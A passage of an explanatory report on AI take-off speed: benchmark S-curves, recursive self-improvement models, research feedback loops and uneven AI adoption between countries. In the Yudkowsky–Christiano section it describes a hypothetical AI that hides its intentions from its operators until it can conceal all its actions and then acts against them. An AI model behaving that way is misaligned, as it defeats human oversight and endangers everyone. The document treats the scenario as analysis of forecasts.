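Later results have ruled out the single logistic curve with its midpoint in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so the length of task could at most double after that. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. The June level should have been no higher, so the ceiling would be about seven hours at most. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.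 METR revised its method between the two reports and doesn't trust measurements above 16 hours, but neither problem is big enough to bring the result down to seven hours.

The two-wave version is harder to test. Its second midpoint came only in June 2026, and METR's tasks are now too easy to measure the newest models well. If progress doesn't slow, someone could say a third wave has begun. Stacked S-curves can fit almost any rising line if there are enough of them, so the model is useful for forecasting only if the forecaster says in advance how many waves there are and when each will end.

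### Altman's smooth curve

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects smooth progress rather than a sudden event or a series of plateaus. In his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the take-off had already started and that "the singularity happens bit by bit". He expected AI agents that do real mental work in 2025, systems that find new insights in 2026, and perhaps robots that do useful physical tasks in 2027. He argued that exponential progress always looks vertical when people look ahead and flat when they look back, but that it's "one smooth curve".

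Altman sells the technology, so he has an interest in making its arrival sound gentle. He also claims both that progress is smooth and that it is slow enough for people to get used to each new thing before the next one arrives, but one could be true without the other. Some people deny that the singularity has started in any sense. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes through several definitions, including the merging of humans with AI and the point at which nobody can foresee the future, and finds that AI doesn't yet meet them.

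### Leaping benchmarks and a steady index

At first sight, the test results of 2025 and 2026 contradict Altman's smooth curve. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve without training. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score. The table shows the best result at each date:

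| Measure | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (August 2025) | 167 |

The mathematics scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the puzzle scores from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026), and the index values from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The two mathematics scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set between the two tests and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but a rise from 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months is still too fast to call gradual.

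Yet over the same period the index rose by about 16 points a year, close to its recent trend. Both can be true because a test score is an S-shaped function of ability. Epoch's index rests on a statistical model in which the expected score depends on the difference between the AI's ability $C$ and the test's difficulty $D$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

The number $a$ shows how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take an invented test with a difficulty of 160 and $a = 0.4$, and let ability rise by exactly 15 points a year:

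| Month | Ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2% |
| 4 | 155 | 12% |
| 8 | 160 | 50% |
| 12 | 165 | 88% |
| 16 | 170 | 98% |

Ability rises by the same amount every four months, but the test score increases slowly, then quickly, and then stops rising. It stops only because the score can't go above 100%, however much the AI improves.

When AI does well on a test, researchers write a harder one. They usually choose problems that current AI fails, so scores on the new test start near zero and soon leap. Someone who always follows the newest test will see surge after surge, even if ability is rising at a constant rate. Chislenko similarly complained that people always watch whatever is about to peak.

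The ARC-AGI-3 results show how percentages can mislead. The best score rose from 0.5% in March to 30.16% in late July, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), and then to 62.7% by 3 September. In percentage points, progress was about three times faster in the last six weeks than in the four months before. But if we treat each score as a chance of success, the odds of success rose from 1:199 to about 1:2.3 and then 1.7:1, roughly tripling every month throughout. We should expect about this much apparent acceleration from steady improvement as a score passes through the middle of its range.

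Some apparent leaps come from changes to an AI's supporting software rather than to the AI itself. On the day GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with different supporting software, which managed the model's memory using features that OpenAI had designed. A chart that placed one score after the other would show a 37-point jump, even though the AI hadn't changed.

These effects probably don't explain everything. For the ARC-AGI-3 odds to triple every month while the index rose at its usual rate, the test would have to be more than twice as sharp as the invented one above, which it may be. Possibly AI also improved much faster at this kind of puzzle than at most other things, particularly if companies were working hard on a famous new test. An index that averages many skills can hide a real surge in one of them, so a mathematician or a programmer might experience a surge that hardly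 shows in the index.

The index has had one noticeable change of pace. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Models trained to reason may partly explain this, although o1 came out five months after the estimated change. If so, the speed-up would be evidence for Ge and colleagues' second wave, but not yet for its ceiling.

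It's too early to call this a surge, since a surge has slower progress after it as well as before. So far the faster pace has continued, and AI's growing role in AI research might sustain or even increase it. If the index's growth slowed to about eight points a year, its pace before April 2024, people would have good reason to call the years in between a surge.

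## Could AI that improves AI make the change sudden?

The Epoch index has risen at a fairly steady pace since 2024, but people who expect a hard take-off think the steadiness will end once AI does most of the research on AI. I. J. Good suggested this in 1965. A strong modern version of his argument has four steps:

1. AI becomes able to do everything that AI researchers do.
2. A company runs millions of copies of it and sets them all to work on better AI.
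3. The better AI does better research, so each improvement takes less time than the one before.
4. Within days or months, the AI crosses a threshold at which it can transform the world, although no earlier version did anything comparable.

Gradualists dispute each step of the argument for a sudden change. They expect AI to take over research one task at a time. They argue that millions of copies of an AI would have to wait for computers to run their experiments, that improvements get harder to find, and that weaker versions of any useful AI will probably come into use first.

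*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers can form a feedback loop together, as long as the gains from one round make the next round more productive. The argument for sudden change therefore doesn't need a program that rewrites its own code. People disagree about when to call this "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026) found that some use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, which already exists, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people.

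### Researchers that a company can copy

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one can run a great many copies. In its review of a 2023 take-off model by the researcher Tom Davidson, Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation of what this might mean. Suppose 20,000 good researchers now double the quality of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI exists, the easy improvements will have gone, so suppose a doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A company that trained its AGI over four months could use a tenth of the same computing power to run about 100 million copies. The quoted answer is that they would double the software in about a month. (Dividing 4 million by 100 million actually gives about two weeks.)

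*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from growth rates. It estimates that the cost of running an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year, it would do about 25% as much as people next year and about six times as much the year after.

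These calculations count researchers, but a hundred million researchers don't do a hundred million times as much as one, because many tasks have to happen in order and large teams spend much of their time coordinating. The growth rates may also slow before AI can replace human researchers. Even the paper's main forecast, a century of technological progress in under a decade, could be a soft take-off by most definitions. It would still leave little time for some decisions, since the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times the historical pace.

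### The loop in numbers

Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends mostly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Let $r$ be the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research ever done on the software) doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that each month's research effort is proportional to software quality.

For quality to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the one before. But the AI doing the work is now twice as productive, which halves the time. If $T_n$ is the length of the $n$th doubling, then

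$$\frac{T_{n+1}}{T_n} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| $r$ | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 |

If $r$ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many fit into a finite time. For $r = 2$ that time is about 41 months, and for $r = 1.2$ it is more than nine years. A hard take-off therefore needs a fast start as well as acceleration, which is why copying matters so much to the argument. If the first doubling takes one month and $r$ is 2, the whole series takes less than three and a half months.

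A fast start matters even if $r$ is below 1. If the first doubling takes one month and $r = 0.5$, people would experience a surge, because the first three doublings take seven months in total and the next three take 56 months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which works as long as both grow steadily. They assume that each has been tripling every year, which makes $r$ exactly 1, the borderline. But they also list several other estimates of software progress. If research effort triples every year, these imply very different values:

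| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 |

Other estimates for language models, computer vision and game-playing AI are just as uncertain, with ranges that extend both below and above 1. All of them come from years when companies were also buying far more computers. The first two rows suggest that new methods help large models more than small ones, so part of what looks like better software may depend on bigger computers. If a company had brilliant AI researchers but no new chips, $r$ might be lower than any estimate from past data.

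The model also treats $r$ as fixed and software quality as unlimited. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress an explosion would produce before it fizzled out. They gave about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. So although they take the loop seriously, they think a limited burst is more likely than an unlimited one.

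### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough evidence for a rapid intelligence explosion. According to a summary by Harris, one of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. Computer chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only because companies put far more money and people into the work as research productivity fell eighteen-fold.

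An eighteen-fold fall in research productivity is not enough to stop the loop. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. This makes $r$ about 5 for chips, far above the borderline. If AI had supplied the effort, and if chips needed nothing except research, each doubling would have come sooner than the last despite the falling productivity. Ideas get harder to find whatever the value of $r$, but the loop fades only if they get harder faster than the AI gets better at finding them.

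In the comments on Harris's summary, one critic made a similar point about economic growth, and a defender of the paper replied that diminishing returns were only one of several reasons for doubt. Thorstad doesn't claim these reasons settle the question. He thinks the claim that a fast explosion will happen is extraordinary, so its supporters have to show that the explosion would overcome all the obstacles together.

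Thorstad also doubts that better computers make AI proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction rose roughly in a straight line. How much this matters depends on the unit used to measure performance. On the usual chess rating scale, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Nobody has a natural unit for intelligence, so it's hard to say whether linear or exponential is the right description.

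Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher David Chalmers is stronger. Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing, who could design a computer, with an average person, who couldn't, even though the difference in their ability was modest. Thorstad replies that this comparison shows the relationship at only one level of intelligence, while an explosion needs it to hold at each higher level too. In terms of the model, $r$ may be above 1 today and below 1 after five more doublings.

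### Waiting for experiments

The simple model leaves out computing power and the time that experiments take. Suppose people on a ten-week research project spend eight weeks thinking and programming and two weeks waiting for test runs. An AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would make the project only five times faster. Experiments are a large part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of products.

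Better researchers might waste fewer experiments, or learn more from small, cheap ones. One commenter on Harris's summary thought that intelligent systems would find ways around bottlenecks. That has happened often in the history of technology, but it is hard to know in advance whether a particular bottleneck can be avoided.

Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turns this dispute into a number that economists call $\rho$. If research output $Y$ depends equally on thinking $L$ and computing $K$, a standard formula is

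$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

In this example, $L$, $K$ and $Y$ all start at 1 and computing stays fixed. If $\rho$ is close to zero, a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times faster, and a million times as much makes it a thousand times faster. Davidson chose $\rho = -0.5$, based on similar cases in economics. With that value, a hundred times as much thinking makes research only 3.3 times faster, and no amount makes it more than four times faster.

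Davidson's full model is much larger, with 16 main parameters and about 50 others. It also lets investment and computing power grow, so this limit rises over time. In the model, progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the economy's tasks, including AI and chip research. Davidson thought developers would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software) to get from AI that could do 20% of jobs, by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. He thought values around 10,000 were most likely.

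The model's central forecast for this is about three years. Davidson expected AI to then go from human level to superintelligence in 1 to 12 months, mainly because AGI would increase research on software more than tenfold. Astral Codex Ten describes the model as a defence of gradual take-off against Yudkowsky's school. But a take-off that starts at human level and lasts a few months is hard by most definitions. Davidson's forecast is gradual only because three years of visible, very disruptive change come first.

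Astral Codex Ten found the explosion hard to remove by changing the model's settings, though it disappears if extra researchers help very little, if bottlenecks are severe, or under the model's "conservative" settings. The dates are easier to change. Davidson's central date for human-level AI was around 2043, and he guessed that investors would not recognise AI's importance until about 2034. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already called 2034 far too late.

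### Smooth inputs and sudden effects

Yudkowsky's case for a sudden change doesn't depend on any particular value of $r$. Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* had argued that very powerful AI would come before incredibly powerful AI. When the two discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that this was probably true in some sense, but thought it gave no reason to expect much warning. Before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, there was one that almost did, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed.

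On this view, technology can improve smoothly while its effects jump, because many effects depend on a threshold. Yudkowsky's most worrying example is an AI that wants to act against its operators. It would do nothing while it could hide only 95% of its actions, because the operators would catch it, but it would act once it could hide everything. The weaker version would come first, but nobody would learn anything from it. He expected the world economy to grow at an ordinary rate until a superintelligence suddenly killed everyone.

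Christiano replies that when many people are competing to build something, somebody will build and sell a slightly worse version first, because it's usually easier to build and worth nearly as much. He applies this to self-improvement too, arguing that AI that is mediocre at AI research should arrive before AI that is excellent at it, and should already speed up progress.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are biologically very similar to chimpanzee brains, but chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change in design can produce an enormous gain in general ability. Christiano answered that evolution did not select animals for usefulness. He argued that traits nobody is optimising often change abruptly, whereas AI companies constantly work on usefulness, so it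 should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might be different but gave no reason to think it would be. In his view, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a small change that opened up a huge range of new abilities, so such changes exist and AI researchers might find one.

The history of technology supports both views to some extent. When AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps, it found ten large and clear ones. The group looked for trends that might contain jumps, so that isn't a typical rate. Several of the jumps happened when a technology crossed a threshold. For example, the record time for crossing the Atlantic fell abruptly in 1919 because aeroplanes had improved for years before one could fly that far, and the first that could was much faster than any ship.

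Since 2021, AI has mostly become useful for AI research in the order Christiano predicted. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's own account, describes staff copying short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then using agents that could write and edit entire files. This is evidence against a jump in AI's usefulness for programming so far. It is much weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's main fear, since he never denied that progress would be smooth before the threshold.

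### Several loops at different speeds

AI can speed up its own progress through hardware as well as software. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build and run factories that produce more chips.

The software loop could be by far the fastest, because new software runs on chips that a company already owns. A better chip design is useless until a factory makes the chips and somebody installs them. Building more factories takes longer still, because it requires land, power, machinery and construction workers or robots. Astral Codex Ten describes how sceptics compare the problem to taking the plans for a stealth bomber back to ancient Rome. Even if every Roman helped, building up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries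 that the bomber needs would take centuries. A superintelligence might design machines that shorten the wait, but somebody would still have to build the first ones.

If the software loop runs out of easy improvements before the other loops take effect, AI progress would surge, slow down for some years, and surge again as new chips arrived. If the loops overlap, progress would go through one long acceleration. The pattern therefore depends as much on the delays between the loops as on the strength of each.

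Money links the loops because better AI earns more, and AI companies spend that income on chips. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that politics can interrupt this. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in America.

Progress from the software loop might also come in bursts. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help more with some parts of AI training than with others, and they expect this to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training has two necessary parts, each using half of the computing. If AI makes one part twice as efficient, training as a whole becomes a third more efficient. Even if AI made that part infinitely efficient, the whole would become only twice as efficient, because the other part would still need as much computing as before. Progress then stalls until AI can help with the other part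 too.

They also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and much of mathematics. These tasks are useful for AI research, so the loop of AI improving AI could speed up sharply for narrow abilities while AI improved slowly at messier work. Mathematicians might then see a hard take-off while hospital managers saw little change. But narrow progress could suddenly become broad if it led to an AI that learned from experience as efficiently as a person.

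### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stood in 2026. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding people and computers. This happens if

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on the Epoch index. The 6.5 is their estimate of how many index points AI gains when software efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (the mathematical constant $e$). With $r = 1$, the condition holds if each extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive.

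They estimated that programmers' productivity actually rose by about 9% for each point the models gained. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers were saying that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and 15% a point would have required more than a ninefold gain.

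The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2% to 4% a point. Programming is only part of research, so even an accurate figure for engineers would exaggerate the gain for research as a whole.

But the 15% threshold depends heavily on $r$. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate, $r$ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. The 9% estimate would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. An average over more than a year may also hide a recent rise, because the newest models probably help researchers more per point than earlier ones. METR called the calibration "very loose" and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

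Most of the other evidence for a strong loop comes from the companies themselves:

| Self-reported measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Under 5% (before Claude Code) | 80% (2026) |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 1 (2024) | About 8 (spring 2026) |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers | 50% (2025 models) | 64% (April 2026) |
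| Share of OpenAI's research computing used by coding AI | 1 (early 2026) | 100 (July 2026) |

The second and fourth rows show growth from a starting value of 1. The first row comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article about Anthropic's figures, and the others come from Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI has also published a chart of what its typical researcher spends on coding agents each day. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduces the chart, which shows spending rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August.

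These figures clearly show that AI companies now rely on AI for much of their programming, but they are much weaker evidence of faster progress. Producing eight times as much code doesn't mean making eight times as many discoveries, and spending reflects what a company hopes to gain as much as what it has gained. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same distinction and, citing work by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes highly autonomous self-improvement as uncertain because AI still struggles with long and complex tasks.

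METR tested AI research more directly with a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an advanced version, but they made only small contributions. Perhaps people had already found the improvements that AI is good at finding. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot in an orchard that has so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. On this view, a new model may bring a quick burst of improvements, then leave the difficult ones to people until a better model can find them.

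The Epoch index has risen at roughly the same pace since 2024. It should have sped up noticeably if AI had made the whole of AI research four times as productive. The gains may take time to appear in released models, or AI may have sped up programming while researchers still have to wait for experiments.

Forecasters disagreed even before the latest figures. In August 2025, the typical expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the typical superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because an AI could build its successor alone and still take as long as people do.

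Outsiders can't settle this yet, partly because the companies haven't published how much of their research budget they spend running AI. OpenAI's hundredfold increase suggests that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If the index still rises at its old pace, $r$ is probably lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the loop is further from sustaining itself than their 9% and 15% suggest.

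## How unevenly has AI spread between countries and classes?

Several of the forum members quoted earlier expected AI to reach rich countries or rich people first. "Reach" can mean four things: access, use, intensity and benefit. We have to check each separately, because two countries can be nearly level on one and far apart on another. A teacher in Zambia, for example, has access to AI if she has electricity, an internet connection and a service that works in a language she knows. She is a user if she asked a chatbot a question last month. Intensity is how much she uses AI, and whether she uses the advanced tools or only the simple ones. Benefit is what she gets out of it, such as free evenings, better pay or pupils who learn more.

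### Access

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) compares the Global North, meaning the richer industrialised countries, with the Global South, meaning the rest:

| Share of people with | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Some use of generative AI, January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

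Microsoft took the electricity figures from Our World in Data and the next two rows from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

Internet access accounts for roughly half of the gap in AI use. Among people online, about 31% use AI in the North and 23% in the South. If the South had as much internet access as the North, and its new internet users adopted AI at the same rate as current ones, about 21% of its people would use AI, and the gap would shrink from 12 percentage points to just over 6. But the new users might adopt AI more slowly, because people who get online first tend to be richer and better educated.

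In some poor countries, a large share of the people who are online use AI. In *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's figures, Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate that 12% of working-age Zambians use AI, compared with 34% of those with internet access. For Pakistan, the figures are 10% and 33%. These estimates are shaky because the method assumes a minimum level of computer ownership, which raises the results for the poorest countries, and because dividing by a small online population magnifies any error.

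Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI. It also finds less use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little online text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Better language support may have helped raise the share of people using AI in South Korea from 25.9% in June 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft attributes part of the early rise to GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than its predecessors, although the timing alone can't prove it.

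Computing power is much more concentrated than internet access. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reported in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* that the United States had about a third of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance. People can use an AI that runs in another country, so a lack of data centres doesn't stop anyone from asking a chatbot for help. It matters more for who earns the money and who can cut off the service. In Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026), Microsoft's head of government affairs for Africa warns that the continent may merely consume AI that others build. (Microsoft sells cloud computing there, so it has an interest in the remedy.)

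### How many people use AI

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI, according to the Microsoft figures in The Korea Times' *Korea's AI adoption rate over 40%, ranks 12th place globally* (2026). The gap between North and South has widened in every period since Microsoft began publishing these estimates:

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
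|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The South gained 3.1 points over the year. At that pace, it would need about four more years to reach the North's current level.

The averages hide large differences within each group. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. (凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives 70.1% for the Emirates, which was the previous quarter's figure.) The United States, where companies build most of the leading models, is only 21st, with 33.0%. In the first quarter it was just behind Taiwan. AI use is still closely tied to income. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and output per person, where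 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

Microsoft can't observe most of these people directly. It starts with Windows computers whose owners share usage data, and counts how many visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. It then adjusts for how many people in the country have a computer, and estimates phone use from the general balance of phone and desktop web traffic. If $d$ is the share of people who use AI on a computer and $m$ the share who use it on a phone, the total is

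$$u = d + m - dm$$

The last term avoids counting people twice, but it is correct only if using AI on a computer makes someone no more likely to use it on a phone. Suppose 10% of people use it on a computer and 15% on a phone. The formula gives 23.5%, but if all the computer users also use it on a phone, the true figure is 15%. Misra and colleagues accept that the real overlap is probably larger than they assume, which would make their totals too high.

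Another adjustment probably makes the gap look smaller. Where few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft mixes the country's figure with the world average. If people in a country share data at half the usual rate, 40% of those Microsoft observes there use AI, and the world average is 15%, Microsoft records 27.5% for that country.

The weakest data come from Russia, Iran and parts of China. According to ETN's Finnish article *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, Microsoft doesn't yet count some new AI services, and it expects China's figure in particular to rise when its next report uses a broader measure. Microsoft probably counts China in the South, because its averages imply that the South has about four fifths of the world's working-age people. The next report could therefore show a narrower gap between North and South even if people's use of AI hasn't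 changed.

### Is the gap closing?

Microsoft says the gap is widening, while OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) says it is closing. Both could be right, because they measure different things.

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most in OpenAI's ranking of countries by ChatGPT messages per person. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that the number of weekly users has grown fastest since July 2023 in Africa and Asia and in countries with low scores on the UN's Human Development Index. But growth is measured against each group's own 2023 level, which was tiny in the poorest countries.

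Suppose each person in a poor country sends 2 messages a month and each person in a rich one sends 40. A year later the figures are 8 and 60. Use has quadrupled in the poor country and grown by half in the rich one, but the difference has increased from 38 messages to 52. The poor country may also have overtaken several others in a ranking by use.

Microsoft's figures show the gap between North and South growing in percentage points, while the ratio is roughly stable. The North's share of users has stayed between 1.75 and 1.79 times the South's. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South, by about 5.2% compared with 4.7% in the North, each relative to its own level.

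OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) can't settle how unevenly AI has spread between countries, because it ranks them without showing how far apart they are. It also covers only accounts that individuals manage, and leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, which are probably more common in rich countries.

Anthropic reported in January 2026 that use of Claude was "persistently uneven" worldwide, with little convergence between countries, although American states were becoming more alike in their use. The report used a million conversations from one week in November 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*.

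### How much they use it

Anthropic's index divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* reports that scores in the June 2026 edition ran from 6.40 in Australia to 0.14 in Haiti, a 46-fold difference.

The Claude index counts how much people use AI as well as how many do. Comparing it with Microsoft's second-quarter figures, which Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica* gives for Latin America, suggests that counting users understates the inequality:

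| Country | Share of people using AI (Microsoft) | Claude index (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% | 5.81 |
| Costa Rica | 29.7% | 1.57 |
| Colombia | 25.9% | 1.18 |
| Mexico | 21.4% | 0.63 |
| Brazil | 20.2% | 0.96 |

Singapore has three times Mexico's share of AI users but about nine times its Claude use per person. Some of this difference must arise because Claude is popular with programmers and has far fewer casual users than ChatGPT. Mexico is slightly ahead of Brazil on one measure and well behind on the other, so a single company's customers are a poor guide to a country's use of AI. The index also can't show growth, because a country whose Claude use triples keeps the same score if world use triples too.

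In an earlier edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic found that countries with 1% more output per person used Claude 0.7% more per person. At that rate, a country ten times richer would use Claude about five times as much per person. Anthropic later wrote that income explains the unevenness well. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes that claim and also argues that Anthropic's research doesn't support a newspaper headline about AI deepening inequality. A correlation with income could reflect internet access, schooling or the number of office jobs, which all tend to rise with income.

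National averages can also hide differences between regions and occupations. India is the second-largest user of Claude in total but 101st of 116 countries per working-age person, according to The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026). Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi account for more than half of India's use, and 45.2% of the tasks belong to software occupations.

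OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) reports that a typical "power user" uses about seven times as much of its models' "thinking capabilities" as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some use three times as much per person as others. Income isn't the only cause, since OpenAI found Vietnam and Pakistan among the top users of its agentic tools, which carry out tasks in several steps. The company published these figures to promote its programmes for governments, and "thinking capabilities" is its own measure of how advanced people's use is.

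People in different countries also use AI for different things. In May 2026, studying made up 51.5% of Claude conversations in Tunisia, compared with 16.5% worldwide, according to THD's *IA : la Tunisie se classe 48e sur 121 pays*. Work made up 27.9% in Tunisia and 43.4% worldwide. Tunisia's share for studying was 42.7% in April, and such a large rise in one month probably reflects exams or a small sample more than the economy. But Microsoft finds a similar pattern for its Copilot assistant, with more homework and learning in the South and more shopping research and advice in the North. An hour of homework help might be worth more in the long run than an hour of shopping help, but message counts don't measure long-run value.

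### Education, age and sex

Within a country, AI use varies with education about as sharply as it varies with income between countries. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of US adults whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and 34% had. The share was 18% among people with a high-school education or less and about half among college graduates. The gap by age was even wider, with 58% of adults under 30 having used it and 10% of those aged 65 or over. An earlier Pew survey, which Misra and colleagues cite, had found 23% overall and 6% in the oldest group, so use was growing across groups but from very different levels.

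"Ever used" includes people who tried AI only once, and these figures predate most of the AI agents that people now use at work. Newer data from OpenAI show that people over 35 send a growing share of messages in almost every country. In France and Czechia, their share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year. Under-35s still sent the largest share in early 2026. OpenAI's data include only users who told the company their age.

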